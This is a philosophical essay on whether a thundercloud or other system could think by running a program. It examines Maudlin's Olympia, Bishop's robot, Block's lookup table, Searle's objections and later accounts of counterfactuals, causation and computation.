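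- **Supervenience.** What a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity going on in it during that period.

Sufficiency is the strong AI thesis applied to experience, and necessity adds that computation is essential to experience. Maudlin defended supervenience by pointing out that experiences happen at specific times. Sam, for example, has a toothache at 12:05, and researchers can cause a pain at a given time by stimulating a particular area of the brain. Maudlin needed only a modest consequence of supervenience, that a motionless object with no causal contact with a system cannot give it a toothache or take one away.

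Maudlin asked how little a machine could do while still running a program or, in his words, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" His argument did not rely on strange materials seeming silly. He found it incomprehensible how pulses of water in pipes might produce a toothache, but no less incomprehensible how impulses in neurons do.

Maudlin starts with Klara, which can be any machine that runs the program for toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step Klara reads a trough, then fills it, empties it or leaves it alone, and moves to another. Because the program and the input are fixed, so is the order of the visits. He therefore rearranges the troughs so that Klara works along the row from left to right. If Klara has to return to a trough, he puts a second one at the later place and joins the two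 with a pipe.

An arm that travels along the row can now do Klara's job. It knocks out the plug of each trough Klara would have emptied, and a hose on the arm fills each trough Klara would have filled. The arm makes the right changes in the right order, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. It processes no information, so by the necessity claim it has no toothache.

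To supply the missing counterfactuals, Maudlin adds a float to each trough, latched at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases each latch as it passes. The float then moves only if the level is wrong, pulling a chain that drags a block of wood out of the gears of a complete copy of Klara. Each step has its own copy, frozen in the state Klara would have reached by then. Another chain stops the arm, and the copy continues the program. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia, after a character in a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann.

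Olympia does what the program prescribes no matter what is in the troughs, so it is running the program. By the sufficiency claim, it has a toothache when it runs on the original input. But on that input no float moves and every copy stays frozen. If somebody disconnects the copies and runs the machine again on that input, the activity is exactly the same, so by supervenience the toothache is still there. Yet only the arm is left doing anything, and by the necessity claim it cannot have a toothache.

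Maudlin also describes two smaller changes, in case removing so much machinery makes some physical difference. In the first, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, touching nothing. A copy would now jam as soon as its block came out, so Olympia is no longer running the program. In the second, the chains slowly rust until one day they would snap if a float pulled on them. According to the computational theory, the toothache stops that day, although nothing else about the run has changed. He compares this to a pinball table where someone removes a few pins that the ball never goes near. The ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though a ball launched differently would now end up somewhere else.

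*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) treats Olympia as the replay of a recording and says the argument assumes, without stating it, that such a machine is too simple to be conscious. This isn't quite fair to Maudlin, who says that for all he knows troughs and hoses could have toothaches. His only reason for denying that the arm has one is that the computational theory implies it doesn't. But someone who rejects the necessity claim could avoid the contradiction by accepting that the arm has a toothache. That comes close to adopting the pattern version of the thesis, since the arm's movements follow the right order without responding to one another.

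### Bishop's robot

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, removes the unused parts one at a time. He begins with a simple machine described by Turing, a wheel that clicks through three positions unless somebody applies a brake. A full description of the wheel has to branch, because the next position depends on the brake. If we know that the brake will stay off for seven clicks, we can reduce the description to a single sequence, such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. Bishop argues that the same is true of any computer whose input is fixed beforehand, and with Putnam's construction we can find a single sequence of states like this in a rock or a cloud.

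Bishop then imagines two robots looking at a red square and repeatedly reporting its colour. The first, R1, has a program that is supposed to give it experiences. The second, R2, goes through the same states in a fixed order, and gets them from an arbitrary physical system under Putnam's mapping. If counterfactuals matter, only R1 sees red. Now suppose an engineer deletes, one at a time, the branches that R1's program never takes. Each robot in the resulting series differs from the one before only in lacking code that never ran. Bishop finds it implausible that any such deletion could end the experience of red, and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. If so, any open system, including a thundercloud, has it too.

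Chalmers objected that R2 ignores its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by damaging the link between R1's camera and the memory that holds the current image, so that the memory always contains a red square. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program reads the same numbers as it would if it saw a real red square, so its experience should be the same, as in a person who hallucinates red. This is convincing, but it shows only that R1's experience doesn't depend on sensitivity to the world. The steps inside R1 still respond to one another and to the stored image, as the states of a dreamer do, while the steps inside R2 respond neither to one another nor to a stored image.

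The deletions also remove more than unused code. An instruction might read "if the stored image is red, go to line 40; otherwise go to line 90". When the image is red, an engineer who deletes line 90 and everything that follows from it removes only what never ran. The robot still tests the image and goes to line 40 because the image is red, though it would have halted if the image had been blue. To end up with clockwork, Bishop has to replace the whole instruction with "go to line 40". That removes a test that did run, so the robot is now doing something different. Someone who thinks that the red disappears can therefore say that it disappears along with the tests. Going from clockwork to a rock or a cloud is an even larger change, because the program's steps no longer lead to one another at all.

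*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) makes a similar distinction in discussing Maudlin. It considers a computer that runs normally on one input and uses extra machinery for any other. If someone disconnects the extra machinery, what remains may still perform a computation rich enough for consciousness, as long as it checks at every step whether it has gone off course. A system that only displays the right activity, like a film, makes no such checks and on this view cannot be conscious.

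### Whether experience depends only on activity

A defender of the strong AI thesis can reject Maudlin's supervenience claim. The evidence from brain stimulation experiments is weaker than it seems, because the subjects have all their neural connections in place. The experiments show that activity matters to experience, but not that it is all that matters. Many facts about the present depend on inactive things. For example, a parachutist with a reserve parachute is safer than one without, even during a jump in which the main parachute opens.

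Computation is one of these facts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness, points out that two things can differ in what they compute but not in what they are doing. Its example is a device that computes AND or OR depending on what uses its output. The two switches in series with a lamp illustrate this. A bell that rings whenever the lamp is lit signals that both switches are closed, while a bell that rings whenever the lamp is dark signals that at least one is open. The switches and the lamp behave the same way in both cases. Anyone who thinks that experience is a matter of computation should perhaps expect experience to depend on more than activity too.

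On this view, Olympia has a toothache until the chains rust. The lucky cloud has no toothache, because its droplets never had the right counterfactuals. A replay has none either. The view also implies that a piece of metal hanging untouched among motionless gears can end a pain, which is hard to accept but not contradictory.

It is easier to accept that unused machinery makes a difference to beliefs than to pains. While Ruth is thinking about her umbrella, she still knows when the post office closes, and this knowledge seems to consist largely in what she would say or do if the matter came up. Maudlin accepts that intelligence and understanding depend on such dispositions more than pains do, but he replies that people also use their intelligence and understanding on particular occasions. If running a certain program is enough for solving a problem intelligently, then Olympia solves it intelligently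 with the metal out and stupidly with the metal in, even though its movements and answer are the same.

Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Suppose that recordings of every neuron in a woman's brain match exactly over two periods, but that between the two periods someone cut a connection she used in neither. Researchers would surely infer that she had the same experience twice, but Maudlin thinks the computational theory implies that this is open to doubt. A single cut need not be a problem for the theory, because Chalmers's conditionals have to hold only in nearly all circumstances. But if every unused connection were cut, the theory would imply that she had no experience, even though every neuron fired as before and from the usual causes.

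Klein, in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to avoid this difficulty by treating implementation as a matter of dispositions, so that extraneous structure isn't required. The proposal is attractive because a disposition often belongs to the thing that is acting. A wine glass is fragile because of how it is made, not because of spare apparatus next to it. Likewise, in Klara, the gear that turns now may be the one that would have turned the other way if the trough had been empty. Olympia is unusual because Maudlin put the activity in the arm and nearly all the dispositions in the copies.

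### What actually produced the next state

Another reply is based on what caused what in the actual run. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia isn't computing in the required sense, because computation requires the input to be an active cause of the computational activity. The arm fills the third trough because it has reached it, whereas Klara would have filled it because of what was in the first two. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, likewise accuses Maudlin of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations.

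*Olympia and Other O-Machines* allows that Olympia computes, but classes it with Turing's O-machines, which can consult an "oracle" for answers they have not worked out. On this account, a machine's basic operations are the places where one can intervene on it. A machine that merely reproduces a pre-programmed series of changes has a different architecture from an ordinary Turing machine, even if it would have behaved like one on other inputs. Claims about Olympia therefore don't carry over to arguments that treat minds as Turing machines.

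These replies depend on the difference between causing something and making a difference to it. Suppose the circuit with the two switches and the lamp also has a battery that lights the lamp if the mains current fails. Both switches are closed, and the mains current lights the lamp. If someone had opened switch x, the battery would have lit it instead. So whether x was closed made no difference to whether the lamp was lit, even though the current through x lit it. In Olympia the reverse happens. If the water in a trough had been different, it would have led to a different result through a float and a copy of Klara, but the water that was there did nothing to bring about the arm's next movement.

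Someone might object that the water did do something, since it held the float still and so kept a copy of Klara from starting. To answer this, we can refine the intervention test by holding every part that was idle in the actual run in its idle state, and then changing the earlier state. With the battery held off, opening switch x makes the lamp go dark, so the current through x was a cause. With the copies held frozen, changing the water in a trough does not affect the arm, so the water was not a cause. But if we empty one of Klara's own full troughs, Klara jams, because the gears for dealing with an empty trough are held still, so that water was a cause. Bishop's robot also passes this test if the engineer deletes only what never ran, because the robot halts when its stored image changes.

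The refined test still uses counterfactuals, but the metal between the frozen gears no longer affects the result. The test also excludes the cloud in which an ice crystal charges droplet z regardless of the charge on droplet x. Maudlin would have agreed about that cloud. He discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone cuts every connection between a brain's neurons and fits each neuron with a cartridge that makes it fire on schedule. Neuron B then fires whether or not neuron A does, and Maudlin concludes that such a brain has no functional roles left. He leaves open whether a mind must run a certain kind of program, but holds that if it must, the system's activity has to directly support the counterfactuals that make up the program.

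The case of a replay in a living brain is less clear. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine recording every neuron in someone's brain during an experience and then playing the activity back into the same neurons. In the version in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, the subject presses a button when she consciously perceives a green light, and the recording covers the voltage in every neuron from the moment the light comes on until the button press. If experience depended only on neural activity of this kind, she would see green again during the replay, with no light in the room. Nobody can do this to a person yet, so the paper simulates it in a very simple artificial brain with a light sensor instead of eyes.

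If the experimenters first cut the connections between her neurons, the replay is like Zuboff's brain, and the reply from actual causes implies that she sees nothing. If the connections are intact, neuron A still sends its usual signal to neuron B when it fires, but the playback makes B fire at the same moment. This is like two stones hitting a window together when either would have broken it. By the refined test, A was not a cause, because neither the playback nor A was idle, and B would have fired without A. Yet it would be strange if the experimenters could abolish her experience by making each neuron do what it was about to do anyway. Whether she still sees anything may depend on how much A's signal contributes to B's firing, and the reply from actual causes gives no rule for measuring that.

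### Making the counterfactual parts do some work

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that an artificial system shares the organisation of a conscious one only if it responds in corresponding ways to interventions on its internal parts. The parts responsible for these counterfactual responses must also be "load-bearing in the system's actual dynamics".

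They illustrate this with a machine that has two internal parts, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the value y had, and y becomes 1 if x and u were different and 0 if they were the same. The output is x. Suppose x is 0, y is 1 and u is 1. At the next step both x and y will be 1. If someone first sets y to 0, x will be 0 instead. The part that carries this counterfactual is the register for y, and the machine reads and rewrites that register at every step of the actual run. Olympia's copies of Klara carry counterfactuals without doing any such work. (Kanai and Ma describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, but this is a slip, because the arm is what moves. Their point holds for the copies.)

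Kanai and Ma compare this machine with three others. A trace player replays the outputs of a single recorded run and gives wrong answers as soon as the input changes. A lookup table lists the right output for every sequence of inputs, but nothing in it corresponds to y. An unfolded circuit has a separate component for y at each step, so signals only move forward. Its earlier states do produce the later ones, and it passes the test for actual causes. They nevertheless count its organisation as different, because no single component corresponds to y throughout, and an experimenter would have to fix a whole series of components to hold y at 0. They leave open whether this difference matters to consciousness. If it did, a computer might lose a mind by storing each new value in a new place in memory, which would be surprising.

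A more serious difficulty is that every part of their example works at every step, which isn't true of brains or computers. Ruth knew what to do about hail throughout a walk on which none fell. If the neurons that store this knowledge were idle, a strict reading of the requirement excludes the knowledge from her organisation for the afternoon. It also excludes an unread instruction in a computer's memory. A looser reading might count anything that belongs to an active system, but then bolting Olympia's copies to the arm would be enough to include them. Kanai and Ma's wording suggests that a part must help to produce the current state. An unread instruction can't do that, but a silent neuron sometimes can, because its silence may keep another neuron silent.

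The strict reading seems reasonable for a toothache, which is happening now, but it is too strict for knowledge that somebody has without using it. A defender could require active parts for experiences and let beliefs depend on idle parts as well, but would then no longer have a single account of the whole mind.

### Block's table of conversations

In a lookup table, almost every entry is idle. Block published the best-known example in 1981, and *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) examines it in detail. The machine stores a list of all the possible hour-long typed conversations in which one party comes across as a sensible person. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the reply it contains. Each time the judge answers, the machine searches again for conversations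 that begin with the whole exchange so far. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

Unlike a replay, the table has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. If thinking depended only on what a machine would output for each possible input, the table would think. Yet a conversation with thirty replies uses only thirty entries. If somebody deleted all the others beforehand, the same conversation could still take place, but the machine would contain only a script for one side of it. So anyone who holds that unused parts can never matter must say that the table thinks no more than the script does.

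McDermott notes that the table also has to store pauses, because a person takes time to work things out. Asked to divide 40,803 by 203, the machine waits a plausible number of seconds and types 201, but it does no division during the pause. The reply from actual causes therefore gives a mixed result. The judge's question is an active cause of the answer, so the table satisfies the condition that Olympia fails. But the table has no steps between question and answer, and no separate beliefs and plans that could produce one another. To exclude it, a defender has to specify which inner states must be causes, as an account of minds like Sloman's does. Requiring active parts that carry the right counterfactuals excludes the table for the same reason, but only if the program being matched has such inner states.

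McDermott doubts that the table is as stupid as a toaster. People usually imagine programmers writing the replies, so all the intelligence is theirs. He points out that automatic rules could instead turn a program that models a human mind into the table, much as software engineers make a program faster by storing results in advance. He argues that if the original program had mental states, the optimised version should have them too, with "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". He is right that the table could be produced entirely mechanically, but a rule that preserves every answer need not preserve the way the program reaches it. At some point in the transformations, a program that gets 201 by dividing becomes one that looks it up, and this changes what happens during the conversation.

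### A cloud with lucky causes

So far the lucky cloud has failed because its labelled states did not cause one another, even in the actual run. But a critic can suppose further luck, in which the charge on droplet x happens to steer the ice crystal into droplet z, and something similar happens at every step of a program for thought, by a different freak path each time. Each labelled state would then cause the next, but none of these links would have held in slightly different air.

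| | Cloud without links | Cloud with lucky links | Replay, connections cut | Block's table | Olympia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner counterfactuals are enough | No | No | No | No | Yes, until the chains rust |
| Earlier states must actually produce later ones | No | Yes | No | Only from question to answer | No |
| Active parts must also carry the counterfactuals | No | No | No | No | No |

The reply from actual causes therefore excludes Olympia but admits the cloud with lucky links, whose steps are still accidental. Someone might accept this, reasoning that a cloud whose states cause one another is no longer just matching a list. If she doesn't, she has to require links that would also have held in other winds, which brings counterfactuals back. But whether the links would have held in slightly different air depends on the droplets that actually interacted and their surroundings, so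 she can require such links without giving any role to a spare copy of Klara that never moves.

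## What the argument shows about strong AI

The strength of the thundercloud argument against the strong AI thesis depends on what a version of the thesis requires of a thing before it counts as thinking. The argument is weaker against versions that require more, because fewer clouds meet their requirements.

| What a thing has to do in order to think | Which clouds qualify |
|---|---|
| Match the program under some mapping, even one that somebody devises afterwards | All of them |
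| Match the program under a mapping that somebody fixed beforehand | Only an astronomically lucky one |
| Match it in that way, with each labelled state causing the next | Only a cloud with lucky links |
| Match it through links that would also have held in other winds | No cloud that matches by accident |

Anyone who finds a thinking cloud absurd has to reject the version of strong AI that requires only the right pattern. The argument fails against a version that requires causal links that would still have held if the wind had been different. The argument is less decisive when the cloud has the right causal links only by luck, since some people will accept that such a cloud thinks.

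In his review of Penrose, Sloman divided the thesis more finely, into his eight versions, and traced some of the confusion about it to different ideas of how a program must relate to behaviour. This relation distinguishes a script from a transcript, even when both contain the same words. Actors say the words because they are in the script, while a transcript contains them because somebody said them. A computer's program is like a script. The run that somebody wrote down before the storm is neither a script nor a transcript, because the cloud doesn't follow it and it isn't a record of what the cloud did.

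His verdict that the excessively strong versions are worth neither attacking nor defending is a little unfair to those who attack them. (A version is stronger if it sets a lower bar for having a mind.) People do say that a mind is just a pattern, and the example of a thundercloud quickly gets them to explain what else they mean. But he was right that refuting these versions achieves little, since it leaves open whether a computer could think.

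Sloman also thought that the weaker versions remain problematic. Penrose and Searle both treated the algorithm as the central idea of AI, but Sloman argued that a system's architecture matters more for explaining mental abilities. A textbook algorithm takes an input, goes through some steps and stops with an answer. Ruth's afternoon has no such stopping point. She walks, listens to the rain and keeps an eye on the time, and any of these activities can interrupt the others. A computer with a single processor would have to take turns among them, keeping each one's latest results in memory until the others needed them. Whether taking turns is enough for a mind is a real question about the weaker versions, and the thundercloud argument does not help to answer it.

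Sloman considered the existing concept of consciousness too vague and muddled for science, and expected a theory-based classification of mental states and processes to replace it. If he is right, some questions about whether a machine is conscious have no definite answer yet. His view is more persuasive for borderline cases, such as delirium, than for a toothache, which seems definite to the person who has it.

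### Searle's stomach

Searle brought up his stomach in 1980 while answering the systems reply to the Chinese room. According to this reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts, Searle added that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, because people can treat what goes in and what comes out as information. He thought that if the systems reply were right, minds would be everywhere.

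A stomach is harder to dismiss than a cloud that matches a program by chance, because the stomach's states produce one another. When food stretches it, cells in its lining release a hormone that makes other cells release acid, and once the contents are acidic enough, they release less of the hormone. An experimenter can interrupt this loop and predict the result. A defender of the production version therefore has to say that the stomach is running the wrong program. It responds to a hamburger, but nothing in it corresponds to a customer who storms out without paying, so it can't work out whether he ate the hamburger. Someone could find the story in the stomach only by devising a mapping afterwards, as with a cloud.

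Searle had anticipated a simpler answer, that the room processes information while the stomach only processes food. He replied that, for the man in the room, the Chinese symbols contain no more information than the food does, and that the symbols mean something only to the Chinese speakers outside.

### Does computation need an observer?

This reply relies on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality, or being about something. Ruth's belief is about the rain whether or not anyone else knows she has it, and Searle calls this intrinsic, but the word "rain" on a page is about rain only because people use it that way. By 1992 he had extended the point from the meanings of symbols to the symbols themselves. Physics describes voltages, but on his view a voltage is a 1 only for somebody who treats it as one.

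On his website Reducing Suffering, the writer Brian Tomasik gives an example of how much this can matter. A circuit receives 0001 twice and produces 0010. We would normally say it added 1 and 1 to get 2. But if we read the digits from right to left, it turned 8 and 8 into 4, and if we instead swap the 0s and 1s, it turned 14 and 14 into 13. Nothing in this single operation makes any one reading the correct one.

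Searle therefore has an argument against the strong AI thesis that doesn't depend on the cloud example. Computation exists only relative to an observer, but having a mind doesn't, since Ruth's headache would hurt even if nobody else existed. So having a mind cannot consist in running a program. This would follow even if every physical system had only one plausible computational interpretation, because an observer would still have to interpret it that way. And since observers have minds, explaining minds by computation and computation by observers is circular.

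Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reject the premise that computation exists only relative to an observer. They distinguish interpreting a system from implementing a computation. People choose to call a voltage "1", and engineers set the threshold above which a voltage counts as high, but "the labelling does not make the gate switch". Whether the voltage opens a gate or changes what the circuit does later is a fact about the device.

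"Could a Thundercloud Think?" accepts that labels are arbitrary. It makes no difference whether a positive charge in the cloud stands for 1 or 0. A scientist also has to choose which parts of a system to consider, which of their states to distinguish and what interventions to make. These choices can turn out to be wrong, so they are not arbitrary in the same way. If droplets x and y determined droplet z, z would change in certain ways when an experimenter reversed the charge on x, but z does not change in those ways.

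Once a scientist has made these choices, Ma and Kanai argue, the system's own behaviour can determine how finely to divide its states. One measure they mention is effective information, which is roughly how much we learn about the next state from knowing the present one, when the present one is set at random. Consider a garden gate that nobody is using. If it is latched, it stays latched. If it is loose, the wind leaves it in one of three positions, each equally likely. Suppose we set the gate equally often to each of its four states, latched or one of the three loose positions. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If we know the gate was latched, no uncertainty remains. If we know it was in a particular loose position, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, remains. The effective information is 2 − ¾ × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits. If we distinguish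 only latched from loose, and set the gate to each equally often, each state determines the next, and the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description is more informative because of how the latch and the wind behave, regardless of what anyone wants to know about the gate.

Ma and Kanai set two requirements for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. The property must stay the same when names change, as a triangle's angles do when the axes are rotated. It must also depend on several variables that constrain one another in a way an experimenter can detect by changing them. The bending metal strip in a thermostat meets only the first requirement. It bends when heated whatever we call the bending, but it is too simple to have several interacting variables.

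Accepting the requirement about names means conceding a good deal to Searle. Whether a circuit is adding depends on how its states are named, since the same circuit can be adding 1 and 1 or doing something odd to 14 and 14. The way its output depends on its inputs stays the same under any naming. A defender of the strong AI thesis therefore can't identify the right program by what its symbols mean to programmers, for example by calling it a program for understanding stories. She has to describe its structure and then explain how anything with that structure comes to have thoughts about hamburgers. Sloman's appeal to causal loops through the environment was an attempt to do this.

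Ma and Kanai's reply still seems to answer the general claim that computation needs an observer, but it does not show that each system has only one computational structure. They acknowledge that different measures can favour different divisions of the same system, and more than one choice of variables can pass every test. The contrived mappings of neural networks, for example, passed tests under a great many interventions. If a system has many structures, it is harder to tell which of them matters to consciousness, but the structures would exist without an observer.

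### Minds as a matter of interpretation

Tomasik agrees with Searle that computation depends on interpretation, but he thinks that having a mind does too. On his view, physics is real and objective, while consciousness is something that people attribute to physical systems, and there is no further fact about whether the attribution is right.

He does not conclude that all attributions are equally good. He proposes to consider every interpretation of a system at once and to give the better ones more weight. If *p* is a physical system, *i* an interpretation and *c*(*p*, *i*) the computation that *p* performs under *i*, then

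overall moral value of *p* = Σ *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*, *c*(*p*, *i*))

where the sum runs over all interpretations, *V* is how much the computation matters morally, and the weights *w* add up to 1. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple and if the system would reliably have continued to fit it in other circumstances. For simplicity, he suggests making the weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the system's states into the computation's.

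The ten droplets that match a program for ten steps each have two possible states, so their run contains up to 100 bits. A mapping devised after the storm has to include this information, which makes it about 100 bits longer than one that gives each droplet a fixed meaning. Its weight is therefore about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as large, and this is also the probability that ten droplets picked beforehand would match the run by luck. Tomasik had a similar intuition, that a contrived mapping of his brain onto a wall deserves roughly as much weight as the chance that random particles form a Boltzmann brain.

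By this measure, a cloud that matches a mapping fixed beforehand gets far more weight than an ordinary cloud. Its mapping may be almost as simple as a computer's, so it gets less weight than a computer mainly because it would not have followed the program in other winds. How much less is unclear. Tomasik counts such counterfactuals in a system's favour but is reluctant to require them, because he shares Bishop's worry about deleting branches that never run.

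So he rejects, with a qualification, the thundercloud argument's claim that a thinking cloud is absurd. He is willing to say that a wall contains traces of a person's present thoughts, but he expects the traces to have extraordinarily little weight. He also says we should normally ignore them because they don't help us make predictions. If a model of a dog's brain shows that the dog is thirsty, we can predict that it will go to its water bowl, but if we find the same thirst in the molecules of a wall, we learn nothing about where the molecules will go next.

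Tomasik compares minds with tables. Any large enough block of wood contains the shape of a table, if we imagine carving away the rest, but nobody concludes that being a table has nothing to do with shape. We call something a table when that is a natural way to describe it, and he thinks we should treat algorithms and minds similarly. Searle would answer that people can decide what counts as a table but not whether a toothache hurts. Tomasik responds that this assumes consciousness is an extra property on top of physics, which he denies. The thundercloud example can't settle this disagreement, since both of them already have a reply to it.

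Tomasik's view has drawbacks even for someone who accepts that minds are partly a matter of interpretation. Simple computations have simple mappings, so they get a lot of weight, and they occur everywhere in physics. He considers giving each of them a very small value, but allows that together they might matter more than all people and animals. Searle would recognise this as his complaint about stomachs. Under Tomasik's view, how much Sam's toothache matters also depends on weights that someone has to choose. He accepts this, and describes his classification as an ethical theory of how to make such judgements rather than a discovery about what is conscious.

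### Which causal powers matter

Searle thought that minds depend on causal powers, and never claimed that the order of states was all that mattered to them. He started from premises about syntax and meaning, and added that brains cause minds. He inferred that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. He then concluded that an artificial brain would have to duplicate the brain's *specific* causal powers, and that it could not do this just by running a program.

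The first of these inferences is safe because its conclusion is only that anything that causes minds must be able to do whatever brains do in causing them, just as anything that flies must produce enough lift. Adding the word "specific" makes the claim stronger. Aeroplanes produce lift, as birds do, but they do not duplicate the specific way birds produce it. The premise that brains cause minds does not settle whether the organisation a program gives a machine is among the powers that matter, so Searle needs his Chinese room to show that it is not.

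Searle and his critics, Sloman among them, agree that causation matters, but they usually mean different causal relations. When functionalists say that causation matters, they mean that Ruth's belief and desire cause her plan. Searle, who says that brains cause minds, means that processes in the brain give rise to consciousness, much as the behaviour of molecules makes water liquid. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, he noted that many philosophers object to calling this relation causal, because it seems to make the mind a separate thing from the brain. He did not accept that consequence, and held that consciousness is a feature of the brain that the brain's processes bring about.

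A functionalist doesn't need this additional relation, because on that view Ruth has a mind once her states affect one another in the right ways. Searle thinks something could have all the right relations among its states and still lack whatever it is in neurons that produces consciousness. The lucky cloud lacks those relations and, presumably, the special powers of neurons too, so functionalists and Searle can both deny that it thinks, for different reasons.

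A better test would keep one and remove the other. Searle's brain made of water pipes comes close. Each connection between the pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and a man follows a program to open and close the valves. Since he does all the switching, a critic might say that the pipes don't act on one another as neurons do. But we can replace him with floats and levers, so that the water in one pipe opens the valve to the next. Searle would presumably reach the same verdict, because he objected that the pipes reproduce only the formal structure of the neurons' firing.

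Searle said much the same about the Chinese gym. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had suggested in 1990 that the Chinese room seems mindless because one man does everything in it, whereas a brain has many parts working at once. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a few of the rules and passing the results on. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese, he said, and neither does the group. A functionalist can't answer this the way they answered the thundercloud, because the workers' actions do cause one another. They have to say that the gym as a whole might understand Chinese, which is much harder to believe than that a cloud doesn't understand it.

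However, it is hard to say which powers of neurons Searle has in mind. He allowed that silicon might work, so the material cannot be essential. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being, which would breathe out silicon dioxide, or sand, if it lived in air like ours. Carbon and silicon differ in this power, but few people would think the difference matters to whether the duplicate can feel pain. Searle needs a way to separate the powers that matter from those that don't, and he thought finding it was a job for brain science. A functionalist can answer that brain science may well find that organisation is what matters.

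Searle could fairly repeat his answer to critics of the Chinese room who said that future AI could build in whatever causal processes the mind requires. He answered that this trivialises the strong AI thesis by turning it into the claim that we can artificially produce minds by whatever artificially produces minds. The production version runs the same risk if "produced in the right sort of way" means only "in whatever way minds require". A defender can avoid the risk by specifying the relations among states that a program has to bring about, without adding whatever else may turn out to be necessary. Her version of the thesis is then false if a machine has those relations and still lacks a mind.

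Ma and Kanai say that their two requirements do not settle the challenge from biology, because a simulation might respond correctly to every intervention and still lack the causal powers of what it simulates.

### Clouds and computers

A computer running a program differs from the lucky cloud because its design makes each state lead to the next under a wide range of conditions. The voltages in a chip vary slightly all the time because of heat and interference. A logic gate accepts any voltage in a certain range as high and sends on a fresh signal at close to full strength. Small errors therefore disappear at each step, whereas in a thundercloud they may grow. This difference is physical and would exist even if nobody had ever called the voltages 0 and 1.

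A weather simulation shows that the contrast is not between chips and water. A computer could simulate a thundercloud in which the charges on ten droplets happen to match a program for thought. Each state of the computer reliably produces the next, but the computer is running a weather program, so the simulated droplets match the program for thought by the same kind of luck as real ones.

None of this shows that a computer has a mind. Ma and Kanai treat their two requirements as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. They list other possible requirements, such as making information available throughout the system and continually modelling itself, and say that each needs its own defence. Many control systems in animals' bodies meet the first two requirements, including the regulation of blood sugar, which most people would not call conscious. To show that a working computer thinks,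 a defender of strong AI needs a theory of which structures matter, and the failure of the thundercloud argument doesn't supply one.

The argument also does not remove Searle's reasons for doubting that any program could be sufficient for thought. He granted that we would find it irresistible to attribute thoughts to a robot that behaved like a person if we knew nothing else about it. But he held that we would stop doing so once we could explain its behaviour by a formal program. This does not obviously follow. If a neuroscientist could explain everything Ruth did by the firing of her neurons, we wouldn't conclude that she had never wanted to stay dry. We would ask whether the explanation was compatible with her wanting to, and we can ask the same about a robot's program. The answer may differ between two programs that make the robot behave in the same way.

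### What kind of objection it is

Someone can reject the strong AI thesis and still expect digital machines to be conscious one day. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sorts 14 objections to machine consciousness by the strength of the conclusion each supports. An objection of degree 1 is against computational functionalism, the view that computational organisation determines consciousness, and leaves open whether a digital machine could be conscious for some other reason. An objection of degree 2 is a reason to think that the right organisation would be very difficult to achieve in a digital machine. Only an objection of degree 3, if correct, rules out consciousness in any digital machine.

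By these definitions, the thundercloud argument is at most a degree 1 objection. If it succeeded, it would show that going through the states of a program is not enough for thought, but not that a computer lacks anything else thought might require, such as real causal links among its parts. Searle's Chinese room is also a degree 1 objection, since he left open whether a silicon machine might have the right causal powers in addition to its program.

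The classification also sorts objections into three levels, according to whether they concern what a system does with its inputs, the algorithm it uses, or its physical organisation. "Triviality and counterfactual problems" fall at the physical level, as does the thundercloud argument. The critic can let the defender choose any program, with any inputs and outputs, and then ask what a physical thing must do to run it.

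Solving one of the two problems in this entry makes the other harder to solve. A defender of strong AI who adds counterfactuals to stop every cloud from running every program must then answer Maudlin's and Bishop's objection about idle parts. That objection is the basis for the entry's description of computation as "counterfactually loaded unlike consciousness".

Degree 1 objections matter less for whether a particular machine is conscious than for what consciousness is. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* recommends dividing one's confidence among the objections instead of waiting for one of them to settle the matter. A reader who thinks the thundercloud argument is sound has reason to become less confident in computational functionalism. She has much less reason to change her mind about machines, because a computer's parts act on one another even if its program isn't what would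 give it a mind.
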